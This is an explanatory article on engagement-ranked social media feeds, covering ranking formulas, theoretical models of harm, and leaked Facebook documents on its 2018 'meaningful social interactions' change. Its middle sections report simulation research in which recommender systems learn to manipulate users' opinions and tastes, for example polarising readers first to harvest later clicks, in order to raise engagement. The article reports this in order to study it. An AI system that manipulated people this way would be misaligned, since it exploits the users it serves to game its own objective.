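# Engagement-ranked social media feeds and the dispute over whether they harm their users

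## What an engagement-ranked feed does, and what would count as its failure

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a person sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023). Software called a recommender system selects and orders the items for each user from a much larger pool. On the big platforms, it works mostly by predicting engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent) and placing the posts with the highest predictions near the top. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes Facebook's version as personalizing content for more than 2 billion people. TikTok counts more than a billion users a month.

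Critics blame these feeds for mental illness among adolescents, political hostility and extremism. The companies reject much of this. Academic researchers disagree about how large the harms are and how much of them comes from the ranking rather than from other parts of social media.

### From newest-first to ranked

Facebook's feed was ranked before it was chronological, unlike in the usual account, where platforms began with a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) and later replaced it with a ranked one. Its News Feed began in 2006 as an algorithmic selection of friends' most interesting activity, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009), and changes in 2008 and early 2009 turned it into a purely real-time stream. Facebook brought ranking back on 23 October 2009. Ortutay (2009), in *Facebook tweaks home page based on feedback*, described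 a home page that would lead with whatever the site deemed most interesting from the past day. Facebook's notice to outside developers, *Simplifying the Stream* (2009), added that likes and comments would help decide what appeared in News Feed, while a second view, Live Feed, would show all recent stories from a large number of friends. Facebook also advised developers to make their stories "highly engaging" to get them through the filter, so publishers had a reason to seek engagement from the day ranking returned.

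By 2010 Facebook was ordering posts with a formula called EdgeRank. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes it in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Engineers hand-coded its factors: how much the user seemed to care about the poster, how engaging that type of item tended to be (photos above text, for example) and how old the item was. Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank, and in 2018 Facebook gave the system a new target, "meaningful social interactions".

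YouTube started building its recommendation system in 2008, when its homepage promoted the most popular videos. It later ranked videos by clicks, then switched to time watched in March 2012, according to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*. YouTube argued in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that counting clicks was like recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. After the switch, views fell by almost 20 percent in a day, and many videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. YouTube wanted to grow as well as improve its service, pointing out that the average household watched several hours of television a day and that the site had "a lot of growing to do".

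Twitter showed tweets in reverse-chronological order until February 2016, when it introduced a setting that put the "best" tweets first and announced that it would turn the setting on for users in the following weeks. In *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow*, the company cited engagement as its evidence, reporting that people with the new feature tweeted and retweeted more. After Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, judged it a standard engagement predictor.

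TikTok did not start with a chronological feed. According to EBSCO, ByteDance launched the app in China as Douyin in 2016 and elsewhere as TikTok in September 2017. Most users spend their time in its For You feed, which can show a video from anyone. TikTok says the ranking does not directly use an account's follower count or the success of its earlier videos. Facebook and Instagram have since started showing more posts from strangers too.

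Ranking did solve a real problem. By Instagram's own figures, users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds before it introduced ranking in 2016. A chronological feed on a busy account also hides most posts, and which ones the user sees depends on when they open the app.

### How the software orders a feed

The system first gathers candidate posts. Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so a fast first pass cuts the pool to several hundred. On Instagram's main feed, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a lightweight model selects about 700 posts, and the system then calculates a relevance score for about 500.

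Next, machine-learned models estimate how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post: like it, reply, share it, watch to the end, or skip it. According to Narayanan, these estimates are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity is determined mainly by behaviour. Two users are similar if they engaged with the same posts, and two posts are similar if the same users engaged with them. Narayanan calculates that someone who uses TikTok for an hour a day generates more than half a million engagement records in four years. Instagram was running over 1,000 models by May 2025, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). Even so, the predictions are poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1 percent of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5 percent. Across millions of people,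 though, small differences in predicted probability determine which posts spread.

The system then combines the predictions into one number per post:

S(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a runs over the possible actions. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a on seeing the item, and wₐ is the weight of that action. Models predict the probabilities, while people at the company choose the weights. Engagement-based ranking means ordering posts by this weighted sum. YouTube's variant applies the same logic to expected watch time, using minutes instead of likes and replies.

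Finally, the platform adjusts the results. TikTok replaces a video that is too similar to those next to it, for instance because it uses the same sound, and bars videos by account holders under 16 from the For You feed. YouTube ranks videos lower if its classifiers, trained on human evaluators' judgments, mark them as borderline misinformation. Whatever the user does while scrolling becomes data for the next round of predictions.

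An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can affect ranking. Suppose a feed could show two posts to a woman who keeps a dog in a small flat. One is a friend's clear guide to pruning apple trees, which she has been meaning to learn. The other is a stranger's remark that people who keep dogs in flats are cruel. The weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a share.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score | Her own rating, if asked |
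| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 5 out of 5 |
| Dog remark | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.90 | 2 out of 5 |

The remark scores more than twice as high as the pruning guide, almost entirely because she might argue with it. The predictions are all correct, but the order depends on the weight given to replies, and any value below about 2.9 would put the guide first. The score leaves out her own rating of each post, though a company could add it. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. If the chance of a high rating were 0.6 for the guide and 0.1 for the remark, adding a term for that chance with any weight above 1 would put the guide first, as she prefers.

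### Who hands over what

An engagement-ranked feed is a form of delegated optimization, in which people hand a choice to a system that optimizes for a measurable target on their behalf. Users no longer decide what to look at next, and they steer the feed mostly by reacting to it. The firm gives up editorial choice, since nobody there needs a view on whether pruning matters more than dogs. Narayanan imagines someone suggesting to a Facebook engineer that posts about work should rank higher during office hours, and the engineer replying that if users really want that, the algorithm will discover it.

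It is less clear whose interests a feed should serve. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, borrow the idea of a principal from AI alignment research. A principal is the party whose values a system should serve, and a feed has several, namely its users, its designers and society as a whole. Their interests overlap but are not the same, and none of them translates into an instruction about which post to show at a given moment. Engagement can provide that instruction because the platform immediately records what the user does with each post on the screen. It is used as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters.

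How good a proxy engagement is for what people want depends partly on how we judge what they want. Their behaviour (revealed preferences) may differ from what they say when asked directly (stated preferences). The dog owner revealed an interest in the argument by replying, but she indicated in her rating that she would rather have seen the apple trees. A defender of the feed can fairly say that people flatter themselves in surveys. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system that learns from behaviour will lean toward them even when its predictions are accurate. This argument concerns the mechanism and does not establish how strong the lean is.

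Engagement and approval can also move together. YouTube reports that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. This is a company's figure about its own product, but it counts against the idea that the trashiest material always gets the most engagement. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues point out that changing the proxy carries its own risk, since moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

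### Three alleged harms, and three possible causes

Polarization in this dispute usually means affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side rather than disagreement over policy. Two neighbours can want the same tax rate and still think each other dangerous. Lerman divides affective polarization into favouritism toward one's own group and animosity toward the other.

Radicalization is a person's movement over time toward extremist views or groups, so watching one extreme video does not count. The claim that feeds radicalize users may also concern only a small number of people. Evidence about what the average user watches can therefore miss radicalization.

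The third alleged harm is adolescent mental illness, chiefly depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders. Rates have risen, and girls have fared worse than boys. Lerman attributes both this harm and polarization to the amplification of predictable emotional reactions, but acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed.

Each of these harms raises three separate questions about cause, which public argument tends to confuse. The first is whether the same person on the same platform would be better off if the posts came in a different order. The second is whether the harm comes from the platform as a whole, including its like counts, private messages, other people's holiday photographs and the hours it takes up. The third is whether it comes from smartphones and the internet in general. For example, if a teenager loses sleep to a group chat on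 her phone, reordering her feed would not help. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, warn that social media and recommender systems are "not synonymous", and that it is hard to separate the effects of a recommender from those of what users create, consume and share across several platforms.

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stay off a platform. If they feel better, that is evidence that the platform as a whole made them feel worse, but the ranking may not be the cause. Switching users to a chronological feed tests the ranking itself, but if that has no measurable effect, the platform could still be harming them in other ways. A chronological feed is also not a neutral baseline, because it too favours accounts that already have a large reach.

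Even a clean test of ranking can miss some harms. It compares people who received a change with people who did not, and assumes the change doesn't affect the second group. But if ranking leads politicians to post insults, everyone reads the insults, including the comparison group and people who have never opened the app. Narayanan argues that because of such effects on people outside the treated group, called spillovers, harms to a whole society would leave little or no difference between the two groups. Short trials can also mislead. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

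### Failure events and small averages

Accident investigators normally start with a failure event, meaning a harm with a date, a visible loss, a known mechanism and a system that can be identified as responsible.

The American brokerage Knight Capital had a software failure on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installing new trading software had missed one of eight servers. On that server, a reused setting activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A code change in 2005 had disabled the counter that should have signalled when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails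 mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

A feed that ranks the dog remark above the pruning guide is doing what its engineers specified, unlike Knight's trading software, which did something nobody at Knight wanted. If the feed harms anyone, it does so a little at a time, with no clear starting point. Evidence of harm therefore has to come from comparing groups of people, and the differences between groups are usually small.

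Studies measure mood, hostility and symptoms on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ from one another. If scores on a mood questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and a treated group ends up 1 point higher than the comparison group, the effect is 0.1 s.d. With bell-shaped scores, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile. Few people would notice such a change in a friend. But if a whole population shifted by 0.1 s.d. toward worse symptoms, the share above a cutoff could rise from 10 percent to nearly 12 percent, or about 190,000 more people among 10 million teenagers. An average effect of 0.1 s.d. could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in twenty shifted by two standard deviations and the rest not at all.

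Researchers commonly measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) for feelings toward a group. A respondent might give her own party 75 and the other party 25. Researchers track either the second number or the gap between the two. If an experiment raised the average rating of the other party from 25 to 27, and ratings had a standard deviation of 20, the effect would again be 0.1 s.d. It is fairer to compare this two-point change with how far the national average has moved over the years in which people say politics turned hostile, though a change of that size is trivial for one person on one day.

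## Theory: why maximizing engagement could work against users

The dog remark outranked the pruning guide because the company gave replies a high weight. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that better weights would not fully solve the problem. They imagine a platform that cares only about its users' happiness, not advertising revenue. It can still make them worse off because it infers what they want from what they do.

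### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. When a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will put them out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely guess that the guest wanted more.

In the model, a user scrolls through items one at a time, and two selves share the decision to continue. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to it, and the user moves to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare.

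While the reflective self is still interested, an item is worth v̄ to it on average. The time spent on an item would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

A session then has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives her expected net benefit S and her expected session length T:

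E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self behaves. If the first formula gives a negative number, the user stays away, and both benefit and session length are zero.

Greater moreishness and greater span both make sessions longer. Moreishness lowers the user's benefit, while span raises it if the items are worth more than her time. The platform in the model observes only session length.

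The following invented feeds show what this can hide. The user's time is worth 1 per item throughout.

| Feed | v̄ | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting feed | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 3 | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

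Three of the changes double the session from 5 items to 10. One doubles her benefit and the other two halve it, but a test that measured only session length would give the same result for all three. The padded feed reduces her benefit without appealing to her impulsive self. She stays longer because it takes longer to get what she came for, as with a repair tutorial split into ten videos.

On the last feed, she views three times as many items as at the start but gains nothing. If the platform made the feed any more moreish, she would stop visiting, and engagement would drop from 15 items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with zero benefit. In a variant where moreish items are also more enjoyable, her benefit can rise with engagement at first, but it still falls to zero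 when engagement peaks.

They also prove that, in any set of feeds, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best one, it must either be more moreish than the best one or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

Engagement can also be a good guide. Suppose that moreishness never exceeds m on any available feed, and that the average value of an item always lies within d of some figure v₀. If the platform chooses the most engaging feed, the user loses at most 2dT + m(v₀ + d)/(1 − m), where T is the session length on the feed that is best for her. With m = 0.05, d = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, against a benefit of around 10. In this model, whether engagement-based ranking works against users therefore depends on whether a platform's content is more like chips or more like salad, which someone has to measure.

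The model also implies less harm than the public accusations do. It assumes that a user's reflective self correctly predicts their sessions, so nobody opens an app that will make them worse off on average. At worst, engagement maximization removes all the benefit of visiting. Explaining depression or political hatred would require a further assumption, such as that users misjudge their own self-control or that content changes them. Kleinberg and colleagues leave the second possibility to future work.

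### Firms that want their users back

One objection is that a platform also wants people to return next month, not just to keep scrolling tonight, and the model partly supports this. If users differ in how much their time is worth, anyone whose time is worth less than 3 per item will visit either the starting feed or the one with more lasting interest. The moreish and padded feeds lose everyone whose time is worth more than 1.5. A firm that counted its users as well as their minutes could therefore spot the two bad changes. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking both and surveying users. If users report more satisfaction after longer sessions up to a point and less beyond it, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.

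Companies already rank content partly on signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, with seven large platforms represented. Several of the paper's authors work for platforms. Five of the seven companies used surveys about individual posts and trained models to predict the answers. These predictions can be weak. One company reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be perfect. Most platforms also gave substantial weight to measures of quality, even when this somewhat reduced engagement in the short run.

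Ranking for quality can lower engagement at first and raise it later. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time by 0.5 percent in the first three weeks but eventually raised it. In both cases, the company's long-term interest matched what its users probably wanted.

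Companies may not notice this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they typically decide whether to launch a change using experiments that run for one or two weeks, which would probably have given the wrong answer in both cases. Teams also have goals measured over six to twelve months, but that is still shorter than Facebook's two years. Platforms also don't agree on how to find the weights that would maximize retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations, and in ordinary usage data it is hard to separate the effect of the weights from differences between users.

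Retention is nevertheless decent evidence in favour of ranking. Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and these users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return. On Twitter they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a feed that brings people back must be giving them something they value. But the feed only has to be worth more to them than whatever else they would be doing. The woman in the example, whose time is worth 1, would keep returning to the moreish feed for a benefit of 5, even though the company could have given her a benefit of 10.

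A user poorly served by one platform could switch to a rival if there were one. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, modelled competition between recommenders in a toy society whose members play a cooperation game with their contacts and ask a recommender to replace those who cheat. Engagement is the number of replacements, so a recommender that always suggests cheats gets the most engagement, because dissatisfied users keep asking for new contacts. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement usually, but not always, produced less cooperation than recommenders trained to promote it, and competition between recommenders generally helped. Real users may find it harder to switch than Carvalho's players do, for instance if they stay on a platform mainly because their friends are there, which a later section covers.

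### Changing the user instead of the feed

The argument so far has assumed that users' tastes are fixed. If recommendations can change them, a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the second method as a kind of cheating that the system's objective does not rule out, because it rewards only accuracy.

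Whether a system learns to change its users depends on how engineers train it. If training rewards only the next click, the reward doesn't reflect a recommendation's later effects on the user. The incentive to change users still exists, but the system doesn't learn to act on it. Krueger and colleagues asked whether it could learn to do so when engineers add a common outer layer of training, which trains many copies of the system side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best.

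The first experiment used a simple game in which cooperating lowers the system's reward now and raises it in the next round. A system that maximizes only its immediate reward should never cooperate. The basic version almost always passed this test. With the outer layer, systems often cooperated, even though the reward was the same. Another standard learning method failed the test in three of five runs even without the outer layer.

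Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. The outer layer improved accuracy faster, and it also made readers' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above 60 percent, so the more accurate systems changed their readers more. But the researchers had built the shift into the simulation, where seeing an article on a topic always increased interest in that topic. The simulation therefore shows that a change in training can make such a shift larger, but not how much real readers change. As a remedy, the researchers proposed rotating systems among separate groups of users, so that no system benefits from the changes it has caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

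The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize its total reward over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" as such a system manipulating a user's opinions to increase her later engagement. They trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to her later clicks, and then to the system's reward. If changing her opinions increases its reward, the system can learn to do so. They distinguish this possibility from actual exploitation, which occurs when a system recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

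To see whether a system would do this, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and had the system send each one 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The "strong left" user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Based on earlier research with social media users, they also assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan.

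Under that assumption, the system can gain clicks overall by first annoying the user. Showing a left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average. If doing so raises her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by more than 0.02 for the next 15 recommendations, the system gains more clicks than it loses. The system in the simulation found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter and switched to left-wing articles for the remaining half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist, whom it had no way of polarizing.

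A crude comparison system that sampled the sources at random and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards. So tampering wasn't needed for good results, but training repeatedly produced it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure what users lose when their tastes change. They compared a system trained for long-term engagement with a short-sighted one, again on simulated users. The long-term system scored 7.49 on engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers valued the same chosen items by the users' original tastes, the long-term system's score was close to zero, at −0.08, and the short-sighted one's was 1.99. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes lowered the long-term system's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score by the original tastes to 6.21.

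Users' original tastes are not always the right standard, since a feed that gives someone a lasting love of gardening has also changed her tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared users' tastes with those they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for natural change. The long-term system again did worse than the short-sighted one.

In all three papers, the only evidence that systems change users for gain comes from simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal argument doesn't depend on simulation, but it shows only that a system could learn to tamper with users. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation, by making users more predictable once they had acquired certain tastes.

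Another objection is that real feeds may not plan ahead. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for recommendation as still largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. But Kasirzadeh and Evans thought that Facebook and other major platforms had already begun to adopt it, and Carroll and colleagues mention work at YouTube and Meta that improved real-world performance. If De Pasquale and colleagues are right, the worst behaviour seen in simulations has little to do with the feeds most people use.

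It would not clear those feeds entirely. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, only less far. A company that keeps the versions of its ranking that do best over six to twelve months is also selecting for long-term effects, much as Krueger and colleagues' outer layer did, even if each version optimizes only for the next click. This extends their argument, since their experiments involved only automated selection.

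### Opinions in a loop

Lerman treats changing users as part of a broader problem she calls functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimizes for and the human goals its predictions should serve. She blames the lean toward fast, emotional reactions, feedback loops between users' behaviour and the system's training, and the collective effects of running such loops on millions of people at once.

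MusicLab, an experiment with real people, gives some support to the argument about feedback loops. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. Songs that took an early lead moved up the list and so got more downloads, and different songs won in separate runs of the same set-up. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a group that was not influenced by earlier downloads, was a poor guide to its success. The results show that ranking can magnify accidents, but not that it polarizes opinion, because the subject was music and everyone in a run saw the same list.

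The models that do produce polarization describe opinions as numbers. In the simplest one, from De Pasquale and colleagues, a user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1. After seeing a recommendation with stance r, her new opinion is

(1 − α)x + αr

where α is the strength of the recommendation's influence. The system shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 stand at about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations, and at 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty. Mixing in some random content keeps them away from the extremes, but it also lowers engagement.

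This outcome depends heavily on how the model defines a matching recommendation. The model gives the most extreme content to people with only a slight leaning. If the system instead showed each person content at exactly her own position, r would equal x and her opinion would never move.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) defines satisfaction as how close content is to a user's opinion. In its model, users also listen to friends and keep some of their initial views, while creators adjust their content to the audience they reach. A system that always picks the closest content produces clusters of users with similar opinions. Taking more of a user's wider social network into account reduces the clustering but also lowers satisfaction somewhat.

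Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask how much restraint a platform must add to keep opinions stable. Their system gets a reward for agreement between opinions and recommendations, with weight w_E. It pays penalties for polarization (w_P), for pulling people away from the opinions they would otherwise hold (w_D), and for pushing recommendations too hard (w_X). If the weights are the same for all users, and a further penalty for recommending content far from a user's current view is negligible, the problem is well behaved when

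w_P + w_D > w_E² / (4w_X)

Doubling the weight on engagement therefore quadruples the restraint needed on the left-hand side. When the condition fails, opinions may or may not become unstable.

All these models assume that people engage with what they agree with, as does *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026). De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them, and the audits covered later provide evidence of this.

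Dropping the assumption could reverse the prediction. Suppose the most engaging post for a left-wing user is a right-wing one that makes her angry. In De Pasquale and colleagues' formula, every post pulls the reader toward its own stance, so a feed full of such posts would make her more moderate. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the same feed would make her more partisan. The theory can't show which is right, because each model assumes how users react to opposing posts.

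Another weakness of these models is that their fixed rules for updating opinions leave out how people influence each other through language, as *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) points out. The paper also cites earlier models in which recommending new connections between users reduced conflict, so even in models of this kind, a recommender doesn't have to divide people.

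### Possible, but how large?

Theoretical work establishes that a feed can drift against its users' interests without malice or prediction errors. This requires either content that leaves people wanting more or is padded with filler, or content that changes people in ways that the training or the company's own selection rewards. Surveys and attention to retention weaken the first route, and training only for short-term engagement weakens the second.

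The size of the drift depends on values the modellers chose. In the opinion model, with α = 0.1, a person's opinion moves from 0.55 to 0.98 in thirty recommendations. With α = 0.01 it reaches 0.67, and with α = 0.001 only 0.56, a change that would be hard to detect in a survey. De Pasquale and colleagues chose their rule to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate it from real users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

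Platforms can better measure how ranking affects users, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom have detectable effects on well-being or polarization in a typical company experiment. The effects may be small, or such experiments may miss them because they develop slowly or spill over to other people.

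## What company documents and insiders show

Companies publish few of their experiments on ranking. Outsiders know about the rest mainly from documents that employees leaked or that lawyers obtained for lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents in May 2020 and again in September 2021, when its Facebook Files series drew on material that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. Lawsuits against Meta, Facebook's parent company, brought out more documents in 2025 and 2026. Twitter, now X, voluntarily published some of its ranking code in 2023 and has released more since.

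Leaks and court filings over-represent damaging material because reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote. These documents are good evidence of what employees told executives and what the executives then decided, but poor evidence of how users fared overall, since any large research department will produce some alarming findings.

### Facebook's new target in 2018

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people wrote fewer original posts. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that the company feared its users would eventually leave. In December 2017, according to the Texas broadcaster KVIA, it decided to rank posts by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

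Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason when he announced the change in January 2018. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" and then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

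Facebook measured success with points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the ranking software had already treated each emoji reaction, including "angry" and "love", as worth five likes since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a post had made a greater emotional impression.

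These values were only part of the calculation. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked material, Facebook used more than 10,000 variables, and the average post scored a few hundred points, though some scored a billion or more.

Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had worked commercially. Time on the site declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users also benefited because they found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. The surveys can't show that ranking was the cause, especially as the Cambridge Analytica data scandal had damaged Facebook's reputation a few months earlier.

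### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint in a memo, writing that their approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Other researchers at the company found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

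Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 percent because of the change. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

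These estimates come from interested parties, and nobody seems to have checked them against a count of the posts. A risk-protection firm did make a count in Spain, and found 43 percent more insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, and the clashes could easily explain the rise.

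The Polish estimate matters anyway, because angrier posts by parties are a spillover that a normal company experiment can't detect.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* carried the same defence. Stone was probably right, but staff had made the narrower claim in their memos that MSI encouraged publishers and parties to be nastier. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that Facebook had a team working to limit it.

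### What the proposed fixes would have cost

Facebook's data scientists later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, lowering this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

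Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was therefore using MSI to decide whether to correct MSI. A short experiment could also have misled the company about its own interests, as Facebook's two-year test of removing quality measures would have if it had ended early.

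In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects.

Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*. In another fix, the company eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to a blog post titled *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. This incentive to provoke people therefore appears to have done little for the business.

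An earlier proposal from Facebook's news feed integrity team, "Sparing Sharing" (2017), was to reduce the spread of posts that unusually active users disproportionately favoured. In a system that learns from engagement, someone who reacts to 1,500 posts has far more influence than someone who reacts to 15, and Facebook found that its most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that Zuckerberg approved the idea but cut its weight by 80 percent.

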